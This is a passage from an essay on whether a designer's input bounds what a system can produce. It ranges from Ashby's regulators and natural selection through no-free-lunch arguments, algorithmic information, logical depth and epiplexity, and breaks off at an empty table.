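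Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as *efficient* optimization across many domains. One commenter on his article thought that even this definition would not separate intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another complained that the measure ignores how many trials an agent needed. That complaint is fair in the case of the homeostat, which would get the same score whether it found a good setting after one attempt or a thousand. The objection about wealth is harder to answer. A rich person who hires a good architect gets a good house, but perhaps we should say that the architect did most of the selecting.

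Krippendorff argues in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* that appropriate selection is only half of intelligence. The other half, which he regards as the creative half, is drawing the distinctions that produce the possibilities to select from. An intelligence test leaves this half out because it supplies the alternatives. Ashby could answer that a kaleidoscope produces alternatives too, and that choosing which distinctions to draw is another selection. That answer seems right when we can list the ways of drawing them, but it is less convincing for something like the invention of the calculus, where it is hard to say what the list would contain or what "chance" would mean.

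Most importantly, the theorems concern what a system can find out about something uncertain. They don't limit what it can work out from what it already has, so the word "processed" in Ashby's statement needs a different justification. The word "powers" also suggests a limit on processing speed, and Ashby later wrote about one that the physicist Hans Bremermann had calculated. Neither point gives the designer a special role.

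### Does a good regulator need a model?

At the end of his life, Ashby argued that whatever controls a system must hold information about it in the form of a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have shown that regulating a system well requires modeling it, which engineers had thought optional. They concluded that a brain must build models of its surroundings as it learns, insofar as it is to keep its owner alive successfully and efficiently.

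They counted a regulator as optimal if no other could give the outcomes lower entropy. Suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different results. It could instead always take the action that leads to the more common outcome. That would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in any given state. If several actions would produce that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one. The simplest optimal regulator thus has a fixed action for each state of the system.

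The proof shows only this, and a fixed action for each state is a "model" only in a very weak sense. Someone who always turns the marked switch to "off" without looking at the lamp has a fixed action for each of the lamp's states (the same one) and is an optimal regulator, but it would be odd to say that this person has a model of the lamp. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator already sees the system's exact state, so it never has to reconstruct that state. Conant and Ashby themselves remarked that it might seem possible to prove practically any claim of this kind by adjusting the definitions, and they acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complicated.

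Wentworth's repair adds a delay and a choice of tasks. For example, a doctor who has watched a patient all day has to leave a note for the night shift, without knowing whether the decision overnight will be about pain relief, surgery, or waking the family. The note has to be as short as possible while still letting the night doctor make any of these decisions as well as if they had seen everything. If two days of observation would support different conclusions about the patient, and some possible decision depends on the difference, the notes have to differ. The shortest notes will not distinguish days that support the same conclusions.

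Wentworth proved that, under four conditions, the note is equivalent to a complete statement of how probable each state of the patient is, given everything the doctor saw, which makes it a model in a much fuller sense. The conditions are that the regulator decides optimally, that information arrives in stages, that storing it uses scarce resources, and that the later information can set a wide enough range of tasks. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. A machine with a single task, such as keeping four magnets near the centre, can do without most of the note.

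Others have repaired different parts of the theorem. Wentworth was unsure whether a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge would hold if the aim was low entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that one does. Many artificial creatures perform tasks with apparently no model in them, which suggests that the original theorem does not generalise easily. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* and prove a new version, in which an observer can interpret the agent as having a model. This version applies more widely, but the model depends partly on the observer and need not be a separate part that one could find by opening the machine.

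The source of a regulator's model matters more to the dictum than whether the regulator must have one. Conant and Ashby allowed that someone may build the model deliberately, or that it may simply develop as the regulator improves. In the second case, a machine can come to model something its maker knew nothing about.

### Why the limit leaves room for amplification

Ashby also believed in selection amplifiers, which may seem puzzling if selection always requires information. His journal suggests that it puzzled him too. In 1953, under the heading "Amplifier works by robbery", he wrote that the homeostat does not amplify, but about sixty pages later he wrote that it does.

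Ashby's remark about briefing a deputy allows for amplification if the deputy can learn on the job or if the same job recurs. The example of six disturbances shows the second case. The designer of a regulator for that table must choose between A and B for each of the six disturbances, which is a 6-bit selection. Each time the regulator acts, it chooses between two responses, a selection of at most 1 bit. If only one disturbance will occur, building the regulator wastes effort, since the designer could wait for it and make the single choice in person. After 600 disturbances, though, the regulator has made up to 600 bits of selection from 6 bits of design.

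Ashby seems to have had something like this in mind. In 1954 he noted that regulation gains when a sequence of disturbances contains repetition, and he cross-referenced the note to the page on which he later wrote about deputies. He also noted that learning is worthwhile only if the disturbance will happen again. Yudkowsky similarly remarked that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had to do their work only once, while the machine had to find good moves afresh in every game.

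The regulator makes 600 bits of selection without breaking the information limit, because it has to sense every disturbance, and each disturbance supplies the information about which response is needed. The limit covers information a system receives from every source, including its designer, its teachers and its surroundings. Amplification is the system's selection relative to the designer's contribution alone. A system can therefore stay within the limit and still select far more than its designer did.

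The size of the designer's contribution depends on the options the designer chose from. The figure of 6 bits assumes a choice from all 64 ways of assigning one of two responses to each of six disturbances. If a shop sells only two ready-made regulators, one right and one wrong, picking the right one takes 1 bit, even though the machine is exactly the same. This is why Ashby warned that there is no unique quantity of design "in" a machine.

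According to a 1953 summary on ashby.info, dividing the credit for a machine between its designer and its surroundings is meaningful only if no variety is lost on the way into the machine. Suppose the designer sets four of the six rows in the regulator's table and experience sets the other two. Each setting leaves its own trace, so it makes sense to say the designer did two thirds of the work.

Suppose instead that the designer sets one switch, the surroundings set another, and the machine turns left if the two switches agree and right if they differ. If each switch is equally likely to be in either position, someone who knows only one setting can only guess which way the machine will turn. Each setting alone provides zero bits of information about the behaviour, and the two together provide one, so there is no answer to how much of that bit came from the designer.

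## Where does new design come from when the search is blind?

The homeostat had a designer, although its surroundings contributed to its design. In Darwin's theory of natural selection, living things have no designer. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, mostly in ways that do not help them, but the few helpful differences tend to spread because their carriers leave more descendants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, quotes an early critic who thought that stating this theory plainly was enough to refute it. The critic complained that for Darwin "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and that on this theory building a perfect machine does not require knowing how to build one.

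Dennett gives the critic's name as MacKenzie and the date as 1868. The critic was probably Robert Mackenzie Beverley, whose book *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* came out in 1867. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley* describes him as a poet and controversialist who wrote about Darwin anonymously, which may explain the confusion.

Dennett accepts Beverley's description of the theory but denies that it is an objection. He compares Darwin's discovery with one of Turing's. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job, and many of the people who did it had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that a computer did not need to know what arithmetic was, because a machine that blindly follows rules for handling symbols can do arithmetic perfectly. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension" and finds it throughout nature. A cuckoo chick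 gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, without knowing why this helps. The caddis fly larva has a food sieve that resembles a lobster trap, for similar reasons. People who make lobster traps mostly understand those reasons, but nobody had them in mind when the sieve evolved.

*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) objects that Dennett denies nature a foresighted designer but keeps one for human artefacts. It cites his contrast between a termite colony and Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, which he says a boss planned in advance. The objection has some force, since Hume's shipbuilders needed little foresight. But Gaudí plainly had some, and Dennett's argument needs only one kind of case in which design arose without anyone's foresight.

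If Dennett is right, a maker can lack all of the knowledge in its product. That doesn't explain where the knowledge came from. The maker's ignorance can't produce it, so something else must explain why the selection process suits the variants it filters.

### Two ways to find twenty bits

Suppose someone has written down a string of twenty 0s and 1s, and a searcher has to find it. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings. If the only reply to a guess is "right" or "wrong" for the whole string, a searcher who never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 guesses on average. If the searcher can ask about each digit separately, 20 answers are enough.

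Both searches receive 20 bits of information, because each begins with 2²⁰ possibilities and ends with one. In the fast search, each answer supplies 1 bit. In the slow search, the first "wrong" rules out one string in about a million and supplies roughly a millionth of a bit. By the time the searcher has ruled out half the strings, the answers have supplied a total of 1 bit. If the next answer is "right", it reduces the remaining 524,288 possibilities to one and supplies the other 19 bits. A searcher who guesses correctly on the first attempt gets all 20 bits from that one answer.

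All 20 bits come from the answers and none from the guesses, which supports Bigelow's objection to Ashby's Geiger counter. Someone who guesses by tossing coins will eventually produce the right string, but without answers they won't know to keep it.

A third search is closer to evolution. The searcher starts with a random string, changes one digit at random, and is told only whether the new string has more correct digits than the old one. If so, it keeps the change; otherwise, it undoes it. This takes about 60 trials on average, even though the searcher has no plan and doesn't remember which digits have already failed. It works because each additional correct digit raises the score. If the score stayed at zero until all twenty digits were right, the searcher would undo every change, never get more than one digit away from the starting string, and almost certainly fail. Whether blind search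 is practical therefore depends mainly on the feedback it gets.

### Bits gained by natural selection

In evolution, births and deaths add information to a species. Motoo Kimura, a Japanese geneticist, estimated how much in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information by how improbable the result would have been by chance. Suppose one in 1,024 copies of a gene is a new version. If the new version made no difference to survival or reproduction, it would have one chance in 1,024 of eventually replacing all the others by luck. So when selection makes it replace them, the species gains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

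This gain has a cost. While the better version is spreading, the rest of the population still carries the old one and leaves fewer descendants than it could. Geneticists call this shortfall the substitutional load, and Kimura showed that information accumulates in proportion to it. Spreading a version from a fraction p of the copies to all of them costs a total load of about ln(1/p) and gains log₂(1/p) bits, so each unit of load buys 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Kimura used a load of 0.199 per generation, which means that the average individual leaves about 18 per cent fewer descendants than it would if everyone already had the better versions. This gives

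0.199 / ln 2 ≈ 0.29 bits per generation.

At that rate, the 10 bits in the example take about 35 generations. Kimura estimated a total on the order of 100 million bits for the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many of the main groups of animals appeared. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can be any of four kinds, so it could hold about 6 billion bits, and Kimura's total would fill less than 2 per cent of it. The estimate is rough because the figure of 0.199 comes from a theoretical principle about how much load a population should carry, and because evolution may not have kept to one standard rate throughout.

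David MacKay, a British physicist, calculated in 1999 that the rate at which a population gains information depends heavily on whether it reproduces sexually. In his model, a genome has G places, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. If mutation supplies all the variation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If the variation comes from recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, the gain is on the order of √G bits, or 1,000 bits for a genome with a million places.

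To see how the gain can be so large, suppose that half the places in the gene pool are good. With sex, a child draws its million places at random from the pool and gets about 500,000 good ones, give or take 500. If only the better half of these children survive, the average rises by about 400 in one generation. Without sex, a child is nearly a copy of one parent, and a random mutation in a genome that is already good usually makes it worse. Helpful mutations in two families also cannot combine, so one has to displace the other.

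Yudkowsky, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, claimed that if half the children die, a mammalian gene pool can gain at most 1 bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. A commenter cited MacKay's result against this, and is right about how much information selection supplies. Each child's survival or death can supply up to 1 bit, so a large population receives far more than 1 bit per generation, but this doesn't establish how much it can keep.

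MacKay's figure for sexual reproduction is a best case, though, because he assumed that every good place adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other places contain. In real organisms, genes interact, so a version of a gene that helps in one combination may do harm in another, and a child that mixes two good genomes may be worse than either parent. Many deaths are also bad luck and carry no information about anyone's genes. Real species therefore probably gain much less than √G bits per generation.

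### The no-free-lunch theorems

If a search gets its information from answers, a defender of the dictum can ask why the answers were so helpful. In the third search for the hidden string, somebody had arranged for partly correct strings to score better. Perhaps somebody also had to arrange the world so that natural selection would work.

The mathematics behind this argument comes from David Wolpert and William Macready, who published their no-free-lunch theorems for search in 1997. Imagine a landscape with a finite number of sites, each with a height that a searcher discovers only by visiting it. A search method is any rule for choosing the next site from what the searcher has seen so far, provided it never goes back to an old one. For any two methods A and B,

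Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B).

The sums run over every possible landscape f, and Φ is any measure of success that depends on the heights seen in the first m visits. The equation means that all methods do equally well on average across these landscapes.

There are only eight possible landscapes with three sites, each of height 0 or 1, which is few enough to check. Suppose the searcher can visit two sites to find a 1. The first visit succeeds in four of the eight landscapes. Whichever of the other two sites the searcher tries next, that site has a 1 in two of the remaining four. Every method therefore succeeds in six of the eight landscapes.

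In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström shows why this is much less mysterious than it sounds. Averaging over all landscapes is the same as choosing the height of each site separately at random. The heights already seen then carry no information about the rest, so no rule for using them can help. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled, face-down deck, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

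Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that the theorem's even average over landscapes is a mathematical tool, not a claim that all landscapes are equally likely. The average shows that a method's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. For example, people have spent thousands of years of working time on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Their methods presumably suit the maps that interest them, but must do worse than random search on other problems. Wolpert adds that the uneven distribution of real problems is not by itself a reason to prefer one method, since it might favour a rival.

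### The conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, used these theorems to argue for intelligent design, the view that complex living things show signs of an intelligent cause. Häggström sets out the argument from Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and only a tiny fraction would produce a complex creature. Häggström puts the chance of hitting one at random somewhere between 1 in 10^1,000 and 1 in 10^1,000,000,000. Both men agree that blind sampling could never have produced us. Dembski adds that natural selection is also a search, and that by the no-free-lunch theorem no search does better on average than blind sampling. He concludes that if natural selection succeeded, the complexity it seems to have created must already have been present in the search method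 or the landscape.

Dembski and Robert Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, turned this into a system of accounts. If blind search would succeed with probability p, and some better method succeeds with probability q, the method has

log₂(q/p) bits

of what they call active information. In the case of the hidden string, a blind searcher with 20 guesses has about one chance in 52,000, while a searcher who can ask about each digit is certain to succeed. The active information is about 15.7 bits. It is less than 20 because even the blind searcher gets 20 attempts.

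In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks ask where the assistance came from. Perhaps someone searched for a good method. But if the average success probability of all methods is p, then at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, since a larger fraction would by itself raise the average above p. Picking one of these methods blindly therefore takes at least log₂(q/p) bits, which is the active information the method provides. Searching blindly for a method saves no information, and the same is true of searching blindly for a way to find one.

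This is a modern form of the dictum. It resembles Descartes' claim that a series of ideas must end in a cause that really has whatever they represent, but Dembski and Marks replace degrees of reality with a quantity that can be calculated. Dembski still defends it. ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) describes his law as the principle that a search redistributes information from existing sources instead of producing it from nothing.

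Ashby could have accepted that description, since he too held that nobody selects better than chance without information. But he would have asked why that information has to come from a mind.

### Is the world a shuffled deck?

Häggström grants that natural selection would fail in a fitness landscape picked at random, with equal chance, from all possible ones, but he replies that we do not live in such a landscape. If we did, the fitness of a DNA sequence would be unrelated to the fitness of its neighbours. Changing a single letter of a healthy person's genome would then be as bad as writing a new genome at random, which would almost certainly produce no creature. Every child carries dozens of new mutations, so none of us would be alive.

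Real landscapes are clustered because similar sequences tend to produce similar creatures. This makes small steps worthwhile, since a slightly better sequence has some value in itself and also suggests that there may be better ones nearby, as a partly correct string did in the third search. The heights already seen therefore carry information about those not yet seen, but the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem requires that they carry none.

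Häggström also rejects some popular replies to Dembski. The biologist Allen Orr argued that the theorem doesn't apply when the landscape changes over time or when several species evolve together. Wolpert and Macready had already proved a version for changing landscapes, and Häggström thinks one for several species would be easy to devise. Wolpert is less discouraging about coevolution, citing "free lunch" theorems in which some methods are better than others (the self-play that trained AlphaZero is a related case). Häggström's main objection, which doesn't depend on who is right about this, is that the theorem's even average is an assumption about the world and the evidence is against it.

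### What is left of the inference to an intelligent source

Dembski's critics agree with him that a search can beat chance only if it suits its problem, so they have not shown that evolution can do without this fit. They attribute the fit between natural selection and life on Earth to the regularity of nature, which leaves open where that regularity comes from. The biologist Stuart Kauffman asked in 2000 where the "good" fitness landscapes came from, and Dembski seems to have got the idea for his argument from him.

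Häggström answers that similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature, so genomes need no special explanation. This moves the question to the laws of physics, where some people will find it just as pressing. But the theorem doesn't help answer it. Calling a regular world improbable requires a probability for each possible world, and nobody has those. Treating all possible worlds as equally likely is a choice. Dembski and Marks make a similar choice about search methods when they weight them so that the average does no better than blind search. Wolpert's warning applies to both sides, since the theorem supplies no probabilities of its own.

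Dembski's argument also relies on the premise that, in our experience, intelligence is the only source of this kind of information. Applied to living things, this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the dispute is about whether natural selection is another source. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) makes a related objection to the way he eliminates alternatives. Dembski infers design once he has ruled out chance, but natural laws may have produced an orderly result that chance can't explain, so the question is whether those laws or a designer explain it better.

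The theorem also applies to an intelligent source. Wolpert applies it to scientists. If one scientist makes better predictions than another in some possible universes, the other does better in the rest, even if both have seen the same data. A designer who finds good designs by trying out ideas, in the head or on paper, is also searching and also needs information about what works. So if the information in evolution came from a designer, we still have to explain where the designer got it. A believer can answer that God knows everything without searching. That may be true, but it is a doctrine about God and does not follow from anything about search.

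For machines, the source of the information in a design varies from case to case. Suppose an engineer has a program vary the shape of a wing at random and test each shape in a wind tunnel. The engineer chooses the test and the method of variation, but the airflow determines the results. The finished wing can reflect facts about turbulence that the engineer never knew, so conservation of information does not support the dictum if "maker" means the engineer.

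Suppose the program tests each wing in a simulation instead. The engineer has typed in the equations of airflow, and every result follows from them. Dembski and Marks have a stronger case here, because nothing reaches the search from outside the computer. Yet the engineer may have been unable to describe any good wing beforehand, just as Thompson, who supplied the rules of chess, could not have said which endings were won.

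## Can computing produce anything that was not already in the input?

If a simulation makes no random choices, its output depends only on what the engineer typed. By the data-processing inequality, the output then carries no information about the world that was not in the input. Yet engineers often learn things by running simulations. Either this learning is not a gain in information, or the usual measures of information leave something out.

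### The shortest description

Shannon's measure is awkward here, as it was for Thompson's table, because the output of a fixed calculation isn't uncertain. Algorithmic information is instead defined for a single object x. It is written K(x), and is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros contain very little algorithmic information, since a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of pi look random but also contain little, because a short program can calculate them.

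A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits of information, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings of that length. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, since a program in one language can begin with a translator for another.

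Now let a program f turn x into something new, f(x). Take the shortest program for x and the shortest program for f, and add a few instructions that pass the result of the first to the second. The combination prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer than that:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

The constant c covers the connecting instructions. The theorem is probably the best mathematical version of the design reading. If x and f are everything the maker supplied, then, apart from c, the output contains no more algorithmic information than the maker put in. The theorem is true, but one can dispute whether K measures what people mean by design or knowledge.

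The bound applies only to the output as a whole. A program of a few lines can print every string of a million bits, one after another, and most of those strings contain far more algorithmic information than the program does. But picking out any one of them takes information, as Ashby said of the kaleidoscope.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). If the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

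Nobody proved it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's library of mathematics.)

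A very simple program could also have found a proof:

1. List every possible text in order of length, and alphabetically within each length.
2. Run a proof checker on each text.
3. Stop at the first text that proves the Riemann hypothesis.

This search would end, because we now know that a proof exists. The program consists of the statement, the checker and a few lines that list the texts. By the definition of K, the first proof on the list contains almost no algorithmic information beyond the statement and the checker, however long it is.

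The proof that Alpöge released is not the first one on this list. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a shorter version five days later, at about 76,000 lines, and there may well be even shorter ones. The released proof could also contain much more algorithmic information than the first, since it reflects many choices that the statement doesn't dictate. Its bound has to include everything that went into it, such as Claude's trained weights and Alpöge's advice. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises *Quanta Magazine*'s description of months of repeated work under expert guidance.

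Nobody could use the enumerating program in practice. Even if the first proof had only 1,000 characters, each from a set of 100, the program would have as many texts to check as there were combinations in Ashby's problem with 1,000 components, and no realistic increase in speed would make that feasible. Checking an existing proof is far easier. In Rubinstein's test of the shorter version, six checkers accepted it within five hours.

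The enumerating program makes the algorithmic version of the design reading hard to accept. Given a checker, a student could write the program in an afternoon. In the algorithmic sense, it would already contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, and typing in a different statement would give a program that contains a proof of any other theorem from the same axioms. If this is what "put in" means, the student could have put in a proof of the hypothesis in 2025, when nobody knew whether there was one.

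The input in this narrow sense, the statement and the axioms, also cannot explain why one attempt succeeds and another fails. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude did not resolve the hypothesis but found a related result as a by-product, even though the statement and axioms were the same in November.

### Chaitin's claim about axioms

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, held that a theory cannot prove theorems that contain more information than its axioms. If he is right, the people who choose a machine's axioms limit what it can prove.

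Chaitin proved a narrower result in 1974. For any formal system that proves only truths, there is a number L such that the system can never prove that any particular string contains more than L bits of algorithmic information, even though nearly all strings do. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system's axioms and some general instructions take 1,000 bits, and the system can prove that a certain string contains more than 2,000, meaning that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer prints it. One can then write a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one like this, and prints the string. The program needs the 1,000 bits, plus about 11 to specify the number 2,000. It is therefore only about 1,011 bits long, which contradicts what the system proved.

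The wider claim is disputed, and taken literally it is false. The axioms of arithmetic prove that N = N for every number N, including numbers with a million random digits. For a number that long, the theorem contains more than three million bits, far more than the axioms. This doesn't violate the algorithmic bound, because a short program that lists every theorem will eventually print this one. The proof is trivial, and the extra bits are needed to specify which theorem is meant.

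Critics also deny that the amount of information in a theory's axioms measures its strength. Adding the axiom "N = N", for a particular random number N millions of bits long, would make the axioms millions of bits longer without letting the theory prove anything new. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen has argued that even L reflects arbitrary choices in how one codes programs, not the theory's power.

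None of this rules out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a line or two to state. Chaitin's theorem restricts proofs about the algorithmic information in particular strings, which mathematicians seldom want. It restricts people who reason from fixed axioms as much as it restricts machines.

### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers of logic faced the same puzzle. One standard measure of the information in a statement is how many possibilities it excludes, so a statement with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A statement that is true in every possible world excludes nothing, so it carries no information. If a conclusion follows from some premises, then "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is true in every possible world, so drawing the conclusion seems to add no information.

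Carl Hempel held in 1945 that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the postulates of geometry, although it may be psychologically new to us. In 1973 Jaakko Hintikka called the problem a "scandal of deduction". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D’Agostino and Floridi, 2008) recounts that Hintikka imagined a clever freshman asking what the point of logic and mathematics would be if they gave us no new information.

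Hintikka answered by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information counts only the possibilities that are really open. Deduction never increases it, and no general procedure can calculate it. Surface information, which we can always calculate, also treats possibilities as open if their contradictions are still hidden. Deduction can increase surface information by exposing one of these contradictions and so ruling out a possibility. Hintikka linked the increase to steps that introduce new individuals into an argument, much as a geometer draws an extra line to prove something about a triangle. He thus gave up the assumption that a reasoner can immediately recognise every impossible case.

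Hintikka's account has a surprising gap in propositional logic, which deals only with whole sentences joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". Surface and depth information are the same there, so deduction still adds nothing. Hintikka could point out that a mechanical procedure settles every question in this logic by listing all the ways the sentences could be true or false in a table. But 100 sentences give 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, and a machine that filled in a billion billion rows a second would take about 40,000 years. Most computer scientists believe that no method is quick in every case, though nobody has proved this.

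This also counts against Hempel. If the novelty of a theorem were only psychological, a computer could easily work out what follows from what, but this is difficult for computers too.

D'Agostino and Floridi propose a measure that does apply to propositional logic. Some steps use only information that the reasoner already has. If either Anna or Ben took the car, and Anna did not, then Ben did. Other steps need what D'Agostino and Floridi call virtual information, which isn't in the premises and which the reasoner supposes temporarily. Say the premises are that Anna or Ben took the car, and that either of them would have left the gate open. To conclude that the gate is open, one supposes first that Anna took the car, then that she didn't, and sees what follows in each case. Sudoku players take the first kind of step when they fill in a square that the grid already forces, and the second kind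 when they pencil in a 4 to see whether it leads to a contradiction.

The depth of an inference is the number of such suppositions that a reasoner has to nest inside one another. A machine can settle what follows at any fixed depth in a reasonable time, but the time needed rises with each extra level. Allowing unlimited depth gives ordinary logic. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore drop the assumption that a reasoner can nest suppositions without limit. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) defends the resulting view that deduction is informative although it is not empirical, and presents the ideal reasoner as something that real reasoners can approach as their computing resources grow.

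This seems a better account than Hintikka's, partly because it explains why some simple-looking problems are so hard. But it measures how hard an inference is more directly than how much one learns from it, since a very deep inference may have a conclusion that nobody cares about.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, also measures depth, but of an object rather than an inference. He was looking for the quantity that increases when matter organises itself, as when life develops on a planet. Algorithmic information was unsuitable because it is highest for random strings, which are among the least organised objects.

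Imagine a monkey typing random programs into a computer. Let P(x) be the chance that the monkey's program prints x, and let Pₜ(x) be the chance that it does so within t steps. The object x is t steps deep, with b bits of confidence, if

Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

With b = 10, quick programs account for less than one part in 1,024 of the total chance, so x is very unlikely to have come about quickly.

A million zeros are shallow because a short, fast program prints them. Random strings are also shallow, because a program that contains the whole string is about as short as any other and runs quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the obvious short program has to calculate pi, but nobody has proved that a faster short program doesn't exist. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution could plausibly have produced it. An old rock may be shallow despite its age, if a computer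 could simulate its uneventful history quickly.

Bennett's *slow growth law* is that a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. So long computations do produce something on this view, and the algorithmic bound misses it because it treats running time as free. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis in order of length is a good candidate for a deep object, because the enumerating program is short but enormously slow. (It would be shallow if some other short program could find it quickly.)

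If design is more like depth than like program length, the design reading fails, because a maker who writes a short program and leaves it running for a year supplies very little of the depth in the result. A defender of the dictum could fairly reply that depth isn't design either, since depth measures only how much work went into an object, and a long, pointless calculation can also have a deep result.

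### Usable information

None of these measures depends on who is looking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer who can use only certain methods of prediction. Call this set of methods V. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average uncertainty about Y that the observer can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest they can reach with it. The usable information that X gives about Y is

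I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

The machine described earlier turns left if its two switches agree and right if they differ. Together the switches carry 1 bit of information about the turn, but an observer who can base a prediction on only one switch at a time has zero usable information. If a small program compares the switches and lights a lamp when they agree, the lamp gives the observer 1 bit of usable information, although the program added no information by Shannon's measure.

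Encrypted messages are a more realistic case. To an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, a message may be as informative in code as in plain text, but an ordinary eavesdropper can use it only after someone has deciphered it. Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer can use any method of prediction. They conclude that computation can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information.

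Xu and colleagues tested the measure on short videos of handwritten digits drifting across a screen. The task was to put the frames in order. In one set, the digits moved by a fixed rule, so any frame determined all the others. Every pair of frames therefore had the same mutual information, which gave no clue to their order. With a particular type of neural network as the observer, nearby frames generally gave more usable information about each other than distant ones, and the researchers could recover the order of frames that were fewer than nine apart. When the motion was partly random, they recovered the whole order.

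The measure also worked better than standard estimates of mutual information for identifying which of 20 simulated genes regulate which others. Usable information, unlike mutual information, can differ between the two directions. This helps because one gene can regulate another without being regulated by it.

Researchers still use the idea to study what information one part of a neural network can extract from another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an internal signal may carry a lot of information about something, but in a form so tangled that the next stage can use very little of it.

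Finzi and colleagues object that the limit covers only the use of a prediction method, not the time it takes to find one. An observer could therefore count as limited while using a network that took an unrealistic amount of computing to train. They also point out that usable information measures how well an observer predicts, not how much the observer had to learn to do so.

### Epiplexity

Their own measure, *epiplexity*, is meant to capture what such an observer learns. Suppose an observer wants the shortest description of some data X, and can use only programs that run within a time limit T. A description has two parts, a program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data, and the further bits that are needed to specify the actual data with its help. The observer picks the program P* that makes the total as small as possible on average:

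|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average. Epiplexity is the length of P*. The second part, the *time-bounded entropy*, is whatever still looks random to this observer.

Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times, and it lands heads 89 per cent of the time. If a program treats the coin as fair, specifying the tosses takes another million bits. A slightly longer program that includes the bias reduces this to about 500,000. If the longer program takes 100 bits, the data have an epiplexity of 100 bits, which is how much there is to learn, and a time-bounded entropy of about 500,000 bits, which can only be recorded.

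Computing can increase either the apparent randomness or the structure in data. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short secret number into a long string that looks random. If the secret has 100 bits and the string has a million, the string's Shannon entropy is only 100 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer who cannot undo the process in a reasonable time, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. Its epiplexity, which measures structure, stays close to a small constant, so here the computing has added apparent randomness but no structure.

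Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computing can also produce structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. They ran three of the rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

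| Rule | Training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
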